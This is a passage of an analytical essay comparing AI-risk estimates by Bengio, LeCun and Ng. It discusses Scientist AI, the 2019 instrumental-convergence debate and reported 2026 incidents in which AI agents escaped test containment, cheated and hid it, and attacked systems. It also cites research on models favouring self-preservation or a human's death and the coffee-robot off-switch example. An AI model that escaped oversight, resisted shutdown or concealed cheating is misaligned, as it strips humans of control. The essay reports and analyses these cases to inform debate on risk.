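Bengio uses the formula to argue that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. This holds if everyone with access is equally likely to cause trouble and acts independently. The chance that nobody causes any then rises from 0.49 to the thousandth root of 0.49, about 0.9993, and the overall probability falls from 20 per cent to roughly 0.03 per cent. But people are not equally likely to cause trouble, and those who would keep access are the big developers and governments. The AI models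 that broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, which would certainly be among those keeping access.

### His reasons, step by step

Bengio has changed his mind most about A. He used to expect superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he shortened that to 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. He was surprised that language models had become so competent "simply because of scale", without a new idea behind them. He thought they were good at intuition but lacked deliberate reasoning, and that a few years might be enough to close this gap because many well-funded groups were working on it. He also agrees with Hinton that digital networks have an advantage over brains because copies can share what they learn.

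The sceptic in the dialogue objects that research often feels like reaching a summit, only for another mountain to appear behind it. Bengio fully agrees, but replies that nobody knows whether there is another mountain, and that with stakes this high, uncertainty calls for prudence. That is a good reason to prepare for superhuman AI to arrive early, but it doesn't support an interval that leaves only a few per cent for anything beyond twenty years. Later in the same post he writes that superhuman AI "could still be decades in the future", which suggests that he is less certain than his interval implies.

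Bengio argues for B on the grounds that anybody can download software, while few people can get nuclear material and the equipment to make a bomb. Many people in history have wanted to kill on a huge scale but lacked the means, and an AI that supplied the skill would remove that limit. In 2023 somebody set up a program called Chaos-GPT and told it to destroy humanity. It was a joke, and the AI was far too weak to succeed, but it shows that people may give an AI such an instruction.

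For C, Bengio starts from the difficulty of specifying what one wants. Legislators have tried for centuries to write down what companies may do, yet companies keep finding loopholes, and richer companies find more. He expects the same problem between people and AI, with a small mismatch in goals leading to greater harm as the gap in ability widens. An AI could then develop instrumental subgoals that nobody asked for, such as self-preservation. In a later blog post, which a World Economic Forum interviewer quoted to him, he listed self-preservation, deception, cheating and hacking among the dangerous behaviors of current models.

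There was little direct evidence for C in 2023. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Bengio on experiments in which a model that had to choose between its goals and a human life "might choose the death of the human". Researchers had designed those situations to leave the model no good option, so the results show that such behavior is possible but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. A few months later, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), a Transformer interview about the International AI Safety Report that he chairs, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

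On D, the sceptic says that people could unplug a dangerous system. Bengio replies that software can easily copy itself, that the people who depend on a system may resist turning it off, and that its growing power may be hard to notice. He adds that a system without a body could still earn money online and pay people to act for it, including criminals who wouldn't know who was paying them.

The sceptic's better argument is that most AI systems will belong to people who mean no harm, so the good systems should outnumber the rogue ones and help to stop them. Bengio agrees, as long as the systems are of comparable intelligence. He worries most that somebody will find an improved algorithm, run it on the huge computers that already exist, and get a system far ahead of every other. Much of the disagreement about D is therefore about how quickly AI will improve. PD could be high if progress comes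 in small steps that everybody can copy, but having more defenders won't help much if it comes in one jump.

### Scientist AI

In January 2026 Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (Goldman 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to solve the problem. Now he was "very confident" that developers could build AI without hidden goals, using a design he calls Scientist AI.

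The basic idea predates Bengio's optimism. In the 2023 FAQ, he was already "quite confident" that people could build superhuman oracles, systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposed using such systems to monitor agents, and that June he launched LawZero to develop the design. 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of an interview recorded in April, quotes him as attributing his later optimism to about eight months of work on turning his intuitions into precise mathematical conditions.

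The design responds to perceived flaws in today's language models. By learning to predict human text, they pick up human knowledge and also human drives, including the wish to survive. In later training, they can be rewarded for pleasing people as well as for telling the truth. When asked a question, a model answers as some kind of speaker would, and that answer may differ from what the model has internally worked out to be true.

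Scientist AI would learn from mostly the same text, but nearly all of it would be labelled as something somebody said. Only a small remainder, such as verified proofs, the outputs of computer code and some scientific measurements, would be labelled as fact. According to 80,000 Hours, training then pushes the network to find the underlying facts that best explain both what people said and what is known to be true. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief. The finished system would take a claim in ordinary language, return the probability that it is true, and indicate how far to trust that number. Bengio told The Guardian that his models would have a "sense of humility" about their answers, as Fortune (2025) reported when LawZero opened.

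Bengio would first use the predictor as a guardrail. If an agent that runs a hospital's computers proposed deleting some old backups, for example, the predictor would estimate the probability of the deletion causing serious harm, and software would block the deletion if that probability was above a set limit. Later, he wants to build agents from the predictor itself. They would estimate the probability that each possible action would achieve the user's goal and stay safe, then act on those estimates.

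Bengio argues that a system trained purely to explain data has no preference about what happens, just as a weather model has no preference about whether it rains. Such a system would have no reason to lie about the backups, however intelligent it became. He says the mathematics shows that, under certain training conditions, there is only a "vanishingly small probability" that the system does something bad of its own accord, and he believes the guarantee also holds for agents built in this way. He does not claim that it protects against people misusing the system.

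The value of this result depends on its conditions, and as of April he had not published the proofs. A theorem about a perfectly trained predictor applies only approximately to a real network, which is trained on a finite amount of data and still makes mistakes. Errors matter most in rare and dangerous situations, where there are few examples to learn from. The certified facts also come mainly from mathematics, code and measurement. The predictor has to use them to infer answers to very different questions, such as whether a company's plan will end up hurting people, and many of those answers are impossible to check.

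Building an agent on top of the predictor makes such errors worse. An agent that searches thousands of possible actions for the one with the best score will tend to find actions that the predictor has overrated. Bengio described this problem in 2023 as an example of Goodhart's law, in which a reward that looks like a good measure stops being one once an AI optimises it. He now proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one model, so that neither gains by fooling the other. That may remove the incentive for deception, but the search can still find a harmful action that the predictor has overrated by accident.

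Critics also doubt that the design will be ready in time. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April, suggested that if Scientist AI were more capable than current models, the companies would invest more in it. Bengio replied that the companies don't yet understand the method and are too busy competing to try another approach. Both could be right, because a company that moves a fifth of its staff to an unproven approach risks falling behind its main rival even if the approach is good.

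LawZero is also constrained by money. It had raised about $35 million from donors by April, and 80,000 Hours estimates that a full-scale model would cost billions. *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (RTL Today, 2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million (about US$216 million) in September. That is about six times the earlier donations but still well short of the cost of a full-scale model. A cheaper option is to retrain an existing open model to behave like a Scientist AI. This would show fairly soon whether honesty reduces a model's ability, but it gives up the mathematical guarantees.

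Goldman's report contains no probability from before or after the change, so "a big margin" could mean a fall from 50 per cent to 10 or from 20 to 15. The formula gives some idea of how much a technical fix could reduce the risk. Scientist AI is aimed mainly at C, the accidental route. If it reduced C from 0.3 to zero and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 20 per cent to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 12 per cent. That remaining risk comes from people who cause a catastrophe on purpose. Good guardrails might reduce it too, by raising D, but only against attackers who can't switch them off.

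Bengio's own worries have moved in the same direction. In April he said that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was "probably even more likely" than loss of control, because he could now see a way to avoid losing control. A small group with the best systems could watch everyone, shape public opinion and develop weapons that no other country could match. The 2023 formula handles this danger badly because it attributes the risk to cheap systems that too many people can use. A dictatorship would need powerful systems that very few people can use, so the thousandfold restriction that nearly eliminates the risk in the formula could make dictatorship more likely. Bengio proposes a coalition of countries that develop AI jointly and promise not to use it to dominate anybody.

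### "Losing control" in the autumn of 2026

Eight months after the hopeful interview, Bengio wrote in Time on 9 September that the summer's cybersecurity incidents were "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI" (Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*). A week later, an AFP headline attributed to him the words "We're losing control". His actual sentence, as RTL Today printed it, was milder and said that the companies have a reason for "saying this is going too fast, that we're losing control". He was explaining their position, though he plainly agreed with it and added that people like him had long expected it. He called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" and pointed out that shutting down a banking system would also be very serious.

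On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". In late November, CBS News ran a story titled *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he accused the companies of offering no convincing technical solutions, and a minute or so later said he was confident that people can create AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". He could hold both views without having changed his mind again, because a fix can be possible even if the people who need it aren't using it. He told the Council that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train or release it, which is roughly what one would ask for if the main obstacle were getting companies to adopt a fix.

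Even high confidence that Scientist AI would work lowers the estimated risk only slightly if developers are unlikely to adopt it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that it works, and a 25 per cent chance that every developer who could build a dangerous system then uses it. The chance of both is 20 per cent, so C falls only from 0.30 to 0.24, and the overall risk from about 20 per cent to about 19. C also concerns anyone on Earth, so one developer who refuses to use Scientist AI is enough for the danger to remain.

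Still, the two views don't fit together perfectly. In January, Bengio's hope depended on the work having an effect within "a reasonable number of years", before the companies' systems became powerful enough for their misalignment to cause terrible problems. By the summer, agents had broken out of containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks, which suggests that he has less time than he thought. These incidents are also a weak version of C in the poll, since companies gave their agents ordinary test assignments and the agents cheated and tried to hide it. But people noticed and stopped them, which slightly favours D, at least against systems of that strength. Bengio hasn't said whether his outlook is still better than it was in early 2025.

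The 20 per cent from July 2023 is still Bengio's latest known overall estimate, although nearly every input has changed since. He may not think the decision whether to act depends on a newer number. In the April interview he said that it was unacceptable to sit and watch while "even a 1% chance that we all die is plausible". The 1 per cent is a threshold, though readers sometimes mistake such remarks for estimates. The FAQ also addresses the objection that such uncertain dangers should count for little. It distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain" and argues that a plausible scenario with unclear details calls for more investigation.

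This is a strong argument for research. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If LawZero's US$216 million reduced that risk by one hundredth of its size, each life saved would cost about $270, which is cheaper than most medicine. The argument works less well as a general rule, because a rule against every 1 per cent chance of disaster gives no guidance when all the options carry one. Bengio thinks that wide access to superhuman AI raises the risk of terrorism and that narrow access raises the risk of dictatorship. To choose between wide and narrow access, he needs to know which danger is more likely, and by how much.

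## Yann LeCun: a probability close to zero

Yann LeCun thinks the danger that Hinton and Bengio warn about is negligible. Lists of p(doom) estimates usually put him below 0.01 per cent. He may never have given that number himself, and the comparisons attributed to him are consistent with probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands.

### The figure and the comparisons

| When and where | Statement | About |
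|---|---|---|
| June 2023, press event in Paris | "preposterously ridiculous" | AI as a grave threat to humanity |
| October 2023, Financial Times | "preposterous" | today's AI annihilating humanity |
| January 2024, TIME | "preposterous" | AI as an existential risk |
| April 2024, attributed to him by TechRadar | below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid | AI wipes out humanity |
| October 2024, Wall Street Journal | "complete B.S." | AI becoming smart enough to threaten humanity |
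| September 2026, Axios | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom) |
| October 2026, Fortune | not worried "at all" | AI wiping out humanity |

The 0.01 per cent figure had appeared by April 2024, when TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave it as LeCun's estimate, "or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". TechRadar did not quote him, and it referred readers to a list for other people's estimates. The *List of p(doom) values* kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes the same comparison, also without quoting him. Perhaps LeCun made only the comparison and somebody else turned it into a percentage.

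If so, the conversion was poor. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe at about one in a million per century. That is a hundredth of 0.01 per cent, so a risk below 0.01 per cent could still be fifty times greater than the risk from an asteroid.

The nuclear comparison is much looser. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in a thousand per century, but many people would call a war that killed hundreds of millions a nuclear holocaust even if humanity recovered. Someone who gives such a war a 10 per cent chance could put p(doom) at 1 per cent and still call it "a lot less likely".

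| Statement | Highest probability it allows | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Less likely than an asteroid | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |
| Below 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| A lot less likely than a nuclear war that has a 10% chance | perhaps 1 in 100 | 80 million |

LeCun named no period for any of these estimates, and he told Axios that any guess is a wild one. His other statements don't narrow the range. He said he isn't worried "at all", but a person can be calm about a risk of one in ten thousand. The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, applies "zero" to extinction, but in the article his "zero concerns" are about that summer's incidents with AI agents.

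LeCun has always accepted that machines will overtake people. Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023) that he said at the Paris event there was "no question" about it, though it would take many years. His remark to the Financial Times, reported by The Decoder, concerned only the AI of 2023, and hardly anybody disagreed with him on that point.

LeCun has had money and position at stake throughout. Until late 2025 he worked for Meta, which released its language models for anyone to download and so had good reason to oppose strict rules on powerful models. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). In June 2026 he was raising $1 billion for his own venture while warning that rival laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). AMI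 Labs gains if investors believe that language models are a dead end, and LeCun argued that they are again in a July appearance (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

These interests are a reason to check LeCun's arguments carefully, but they don't refute the arguments. They also don't all favour the same conclusion, since he sells an alternative to language models and could profit from calling language models dangerous. LeCun told Forlini that people who work on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", but having an agenda wouldn't make their arguments wrong either.

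### What language models lack

Much of LeCun's confidence comes from his low opinion of large language models. When the Wall Street Journal asked whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he answered that these models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, according to TechSpot. An animal such as a cat, his frequent example, understands its surroundings through what he calls a world model, an internal picture that lets it predict what will happen if it acts.

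In January 2024, LeCun gave TIME a calculation to show how little data a language model learns from compared with a young child. The model is trained on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of roughly two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes per second.

Language model: 10 trillion × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

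Child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has received more than 50 times as much data, although a person would need 170,000 years to read the text. TIME's interviewer objected that the text contains the whole history of human knowledge, while the child has mostly seen the basic layout of the world. LeCun replied that most human knowledge is not in text, because people learn it in their first year, before they can speak.

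The number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. Most of what the eye receives at any moment repeats what it received a moment earlier. People born blind receive almost none of this data, yet they grow up as intelligent as anyone else.

In 2024 LeCun told TIME that language models "can't really reason". By October 2026 he had partly changed his assessment, saying in Seoul that they do very well at programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable, according to 凤凰网. He still thought they were bad at understanding the physical world. He said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, yet nobody has built a car with level 5 autonomy, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could.

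The half of LeCun's premise about physical skill has held up much better than the half about planning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human direction, which is hard to do without planning many steps ahead. LeCun blames badly designed containment, but that doesn't explain how the agents managed to exploit it. Physical skill may also matter less to the danger than he assumes, because a system can attack computers or persuade people without being able to drive.

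A deeper problem is that LeCun is himself trying to build human-level AI. *Munk AI debate*, an essay on a public debate in which he took part, observes that he considers language models limited but thinks his own research programme could reach that level. His premise that language models are limited therefore concerns which design gets there, and perhaps when. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thought human-level AI possible within 5 to 10 years, which is close to the early end of Bengio's range. The essay also argues that a threat can be existential even if it is distant, as a giant meteor due in 2123 would be.

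LeCun argues that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works. When a departing OpenAI researcher called in May 2024 for urgent work on controlling AI smarter than people, LeCun replied that the world first needed a hint of a design for something "smarter than a house cat", as Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes him. His argument was reasonable when the technology had no design, but it is harder to make now that he runs a company that has one.

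### A gradual arrival

LeCun thinks the typical disaster story depends on somebody discovering the secret of superintelligence, turning on a machine and losing control of it the same day. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that human-level AI is "not going to be an event". Developers would first build systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot and then work upwards, adding guardrails and correcting them along the way. He expected this to take at least a decade and probably much more.

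He also expects no single developer to get far ahead. He told Fridman that other groups reproduced AlphaGo within three months without detailed instructions. Merely knowing that something is possible makes it worth trying, and engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

This is a good argument against a one-day takeover, but few of the worried scientists' concerns depend on one happening that fast. Three months is a short time in 2024, but much more could happen in that time if AI systems were doing most of the research. Rapid copying helps attackers as well as defenders.

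LeCun's own account of intelligence also conflicts with the idea that AI will advance from parrot level to cat level to human level. He told Fridman that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can simply rank one creature above another, and that people are worse than orangutans at some of the skills orangutans need in the forest. A system can excel at mathematics and hacking while understanding falling objects less well than a cat, which is roughly how he describes the systems of 2026. Anyone waiting for cat-level AI as an early warning could therefore miss dangerous skills that arrive before it.

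After the escapes from tests in 2026, developers had a chance to fix their containment before building something stronger, which fits LeCun's picture. The escapes fit less well with his expectation that guardrails would improve as quickly as AI's abilities.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun thinks people fear intelligent machines because they project human nature onto the machines. Evolution gave baboons, chimpanzees, wolves and people a drive to dominate because they live in groups with a hierarchy. Orangutans, which he considers almost as smart as people, live mostly alone and don't have this drive. An engineer would have to put it into an AI on purpose, and LeCun told TIME that nobody would buy the result.

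He added that the smartest people generally don't want to be anyone's boss, and gave himself as an example. The interviewer replied that those who do want to dominate end up in power, and that this is why humans rather than orangutans rule the planet. LeCun answered that AI systems will be subservient because people set their goals.

LeCun is probably right that ambition comes from evolution and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it. A computer program has no ancestors that fought for rank. But language models can pick up such drives from human text, as Bengio warns. A system could also seek power as a means to another goal, and Stuart Russell and Bengio challenged LeCun on this in 2019.

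### The Facebook exchange of 2019

In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the long argument that followed. The Next Web (2019) covered the argument that October.

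A commenter, Elliot Olds, said that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it can't make money when it is off. Russell then gave a mathematical version using a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee, and nobody has given it hatred, a survival instinct or a desire for power. A human in the model might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell pointed out that the best plan always includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would have interfered.

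A made-up example shows both why he is right and how LeCun could answer. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the human switches the agent off. A designer can also subtract 0.5 for harming the human.

| The agent's plan | Value without a safeguard | Value with a penalty for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee and leave the human alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Switch off the human first | 1 | 0.5 |
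| Block the off switch without harming anyone | 1 | 1 |

LeCun gave five answers when Bengio asked him to respond. He said the robot's reason to preserve itself ends once it has delivered the coffee. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. They would also have to be rather incompetent not to include a way of adding more safeguards later. LeCun added that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

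The penalty in the table is LeCun's safeguard. It works against the plan it covers but does nothing about the plan in the last row. A designer could also penalize blocking the switch, but the agent might then find a third way, such as talking the human out of using it. Richard Mallah, another participant, made this point when he said there were too many caveats to add each one to the objective.

Zador doubted that attacking people would ever be the best plan, since they might retaliate. In the example, a 5 per cent chance that retaliation ruins the task lowers the value of switching off the human to 0.95, so leaving the human alone is better. This argument holds only if people are strong enough to retaliate. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things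 he is trying to avoid.

LeCun compared Russell's argument to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. That is true, he wrote, "but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, also wondered why anyone would build a machine that wasn't aligned with human values. Russell answered that the industry does so all the time, because it builds systems around a fixed objective such as the number of clicks.

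LeCun then said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped optimising for time spent in the app. He meant this to show that people correct bad objectives. Russell replied that it supported his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people every day. Both readings are fair, because Facebook did correct its mistake, but only after the system had been running on the wrong objective. The example is therefore reassuring only about mistakes that people survive and can reverse.

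LeCun and Russell also disagreed about whether a catastrophe can happen by accident. LeCun wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anybody had designed climate change. He said oil companies had been set up to make a profit and had outwitted the rest of humanity in pursuing it. LeCun had already conceded that society sometimes fails to control companies and governments, and he considered this a more immediate existential threat than AI.

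Bengio, acting as a mediator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving alignment, while Russell was not. LeCun replied to other parts of Bengio's summary but didn't dispute that number. It leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of failure, ten times the figure that people now attribute to him, although a failure of alignment would not necessarily cause a catastrophe.

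Near the end, LeCun listed what he and Russell might agree on. Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update an AI's objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective nobody could change. Russell's coffee robot is an example of how this might happen, since an agent that loses reward when people change its objective has a reason to prevent the change. LeCun answered that engineers can alter a machine's objective directly, whereas parents and lawmakers can influence people only from outside.

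Bengio replied that as systems grow more powerful, they can more easily exploit a flawed objective and the flaw does more damage, which leaves less time to react. At the time, he still thought it reasonable to expect a solution. No one changed sides during the exchange, but Bengio later came to share much of Russell's concern.

LeCun's strongest argument in 2019 was that almost no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance, and it then did its task without using the objective, so it could not invent new strategies in the real world. The argument no longer applies to agents that do invent strategies, which companies now sell. The 2019 exchange was about hypothetical machines, but the discussion is now a fairly practical one about how to write instructions and build off switches.

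### Objective-driven AI

LeCun agrees with his critics that today's systems have an important weakness, telling Fridman that "LLMs are not controllable." He proposes a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI. According to a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he listed its components in Paris as a world model learned from sensory input such as video, a consistent memory, and the ability to plan actions that fulfil an objective.

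Such a system would begin with several possible plans and use its world model to predict the outcome of each. It would then calculate

total cost = distance from the goal + guardrail penalties

and carry out the plan with the lowest total. In his conversation with LeCun and Manyika's readers in mind, LeCun describes the same procedure, "inference by optimization", as a way to design chemical compounds with a desired property. A language model, by contrast, has no such calculation to pass before it acts. Its good behavior depends on habits that it acquired in training.

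Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine. The short route through a crowded ward takes 2 minutes, and the chance of knocking someone over adds a penalty of 10, for a total of 12. The long route takes 5 minutes and has no penalty, so the robot chooses it. LeCun told Fridman that the guardrails could include obeying people unless doing so would hurt others.

However, the guardrail depends on accurate predictions. If the world model wrongly predicts that the ward will be empty, no penalty applies and the robot takes the short route. The system also has to recognise harm, and LeCun's world models predict abstract summaries of a scene instead of every pixel, so somebody has to train another component to detect from such a summary that a person is about to get hurt. In 2019 LeCun proposed a trainable part of the objective, which handlers could teach as parents teach a child. Bengio warned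 him that learned objectives of this kind tend to be biased, and that a system optimised against a fixed one learns to exploit it.

LeCun told Fridman that there is no silver bullet and no mathematical proof of safety, and that engineers will sometimes have to correct a guardrail after the system does something unexpected. This is more modest than "safe by construction", the phrase Digital Watch uses for his position, because a design that needs correction after mistakes is safe only if the mistakes are small.

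Russell's argument about the coffee robot applies most directly to a machine that plans its actions to optimise an explicit objective, which is what LeCun wants to build. Guardrails are easier to write into such a machine than into a language model, but it would also search more systematically for plans that the guardrails fail to cover. In 2026 this is still mostly an argument about future systems. The agents that companies sell are built on language models, so even if LeCun is right about his own design, he has given no reason to think theirs are safe.

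### Good AI against bad AI

If somebody builds a dangerous system, LeCun expects better ones to stop it. He told TIME that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and compared the good systems to police. He told Fridman that if a foreign government tried to manipulate voters, the voters' AI assistants would filter out its propaganda like spam. He wants developers to publish their models openly so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind".

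TIME's interviewer objected that the police have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons. Asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI. That was surely true in January 2024, but the danger from guns is a poor argument for making powerful AI widely available too.

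Defence can also be much harder than attack, even when the defender is smarter. LeCun gave an example himself in 2019, when he argued that a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable because "a virus is infinitely less intelligent than you, but it can still kill you". People are vulnerable in the same way. A spam filter can miss one message in a thousand and still be useful, but an AI that designs a pathogen has to succeed only once, and the AI that defends against it needs laboratories, factories and months to vaccinate the population.

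In 2024, LeCun answered that language models didn't help anyone make such weapons, citing a RAND Corporation study that had found no advantage over what people could already look up. He accepted that "future systems are a different story", and a later RAND report, which Axios mentions, sets out nine ways to keep people from using AI to create deadly bioweapons. The later report shows that the earlier finding had not settled the matter, though it doesn't show that current models give much help. Open release also weakens guardrails, because anyone who can run a copy of an objective-driven system can delete the penalty for hurting people.

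LeCun's argument works best in cybersecurity, where good AI can find and repair a flaw before someone exploits it. In biology and war, whoever attacks first may have the advantage.

### Jet engines

LeCun has compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe since at least 2023. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, he said in Paris, because nobody had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets so reliable that a plane with two engines can fly halfway around the world. He told Fridman that engineers didn't achieve this by discovering a general principle of safety, and that manufacturers have no separate safety group, because "a better turbojet is also a safer turbojet". He argued that AI would likewise become safe as it became more useful and controllable.

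Usefulness and safety overlap in AI, but getting better at working around obstacles makes an agent both more useful for most jobs and more able to escape a test environment. People don't generally worry that a more efficient turbojet will be harder to switch off. Authorities outside the manufacturers must also certify an aircraft engine before it carries passengers. LeCun told his Paris audience that keeping AI research "under lock and key" would be a mistake, although according to Digital Watch he has since compared AI to aircraft made safe by engineering and regulation.

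The most common reply is that engineers made engines safer by studying the ones that failed, whereas Hinton says that people get no second chance after an AI takeover. LeCun calls it "ridiculous" to think that a slightly wrong guardrail would kill everyone. He expects many small failures long before any fatal one, and people saw many such small failures in the summer of 2026. People can learn the right lesson from them only if later, stronger systems fail in similar ways, and a system that can hide its faults might not.

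He has also said that an AI will run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". The companies whose models escaped from tests in 2026 have not stopped building more capable ones. They may have judged that the faults were fixable, as LeCun does, but they were also competing with each other. His rule leaves open who has to realise that a system is unsafe, and what happens if a rival disagrees.

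### How low the premises can take the probability

LeCun has never published a calculation, but his argument could in principle imply a very small probability. If a catastrophe requires all six premises to be wrong, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the probability of catastrophe is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, about the same as Ord's figure for an asteroid.

The premises aren't independent, though. The limits of language models mostly affect which kind of AI becomes dangerous and when, so they may not reduce the eventual risk. The jet-engine argument depends on gradual progress, because engineers need time to learn from small failures. A sudden jump would therefore rule out step-by-step engineering, and it would also put defenders in trouble.

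Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of such a jump, followed by an even chance that the system seeks power, an even chance that its guardrails then fail, and an even chance that the defenders then lose. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00125, or about 0.13 per cent, more than ten times the 0.01 per cent attributed to LeCun. With the same even chances, he would have to be more than 99.92 per cent sure that no jump will happen to get below 0.01 per cent, and more than 99.9992 per cent sure to get below the risk from an asteroid. This calculation leaves out catastrophes that arrive gradually.

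## Other deep learning researchers, from Andrew Ng to David Duvenaud

Deep learning researchers as a whole disagree even more widely than the three laureates of 2018. Andrew Ng has published a calculation that AI has a one in ten million chance of wiping out humanity over a century, a thousandth of the figure people attribute to LeCun. David Duvenaud gives doom a 70 to 80 per cent chance by 2100. But Ng counted only human extinction, while Duvenaud counted any future in which almost everything he values is gone.

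### Andrew Ng: one in ten million

Ng's best-known remark on the subject is much older than his calculation and isn't about probability. In a February 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, compared preventing AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He accepted that Mars might be overcrowded in a few hundred years and that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how anyone could work productively on the AI problem yet. Fortune (2016) reported that a year later he said he had no objection to a committee studying the question, "but I don't want to be on it".

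Someone could hold this view and still think that AI will very probably kill everyone by the year 3000. The argument works only if the danger is remote and nothing useful can be done about it, and by 2023 many of Ng's colleagues believed neither.

A week after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Ng wrote in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk?*, that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He said he respected Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the statement, and asked the public who could explain the danger to him. Hinton was one of the people he talked to, and according to Analytics India Magazine, the two agreed that AI researchers needed to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had. However, climate scientists had long temperature records to work from, and there is no comparable evidence for an AI takeover.

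That October he told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) also printed Hinton's answer that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat. This is a good reply to the idea that companies invented the worry, but it doesn't show that they aren't exploiting it. Ng has his own interests too, since he co-founded two companies that teach AI online, and one of his complaints is that talk of extinction discourages students from entering the field.

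Ng published his calculation that December in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. By then he had spoken with many of the leading researchers who were worried about AI, but he still wrote of extinction, "I just don't get it". He proposed listing the steps that a catastrophe would require, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying the probabilities. His example was an AI takeover that ends in extinction within 100 years.

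| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | less than 0.1% |
| Other leading AI systems fail to notice it or stop it | less than 1% |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps with nuclear weapons | less than 1% |

The product, 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, is 0.0000001, or one in ten million. At that rate, AI would wipe out humanity about once in a billion years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but said he believed the risk was "vanishingly small" regardless.

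Bengio also multiplied probabilities and got a result two million times as high. He was probably counting a wider range of disasters, but that can't explain most of the difference.

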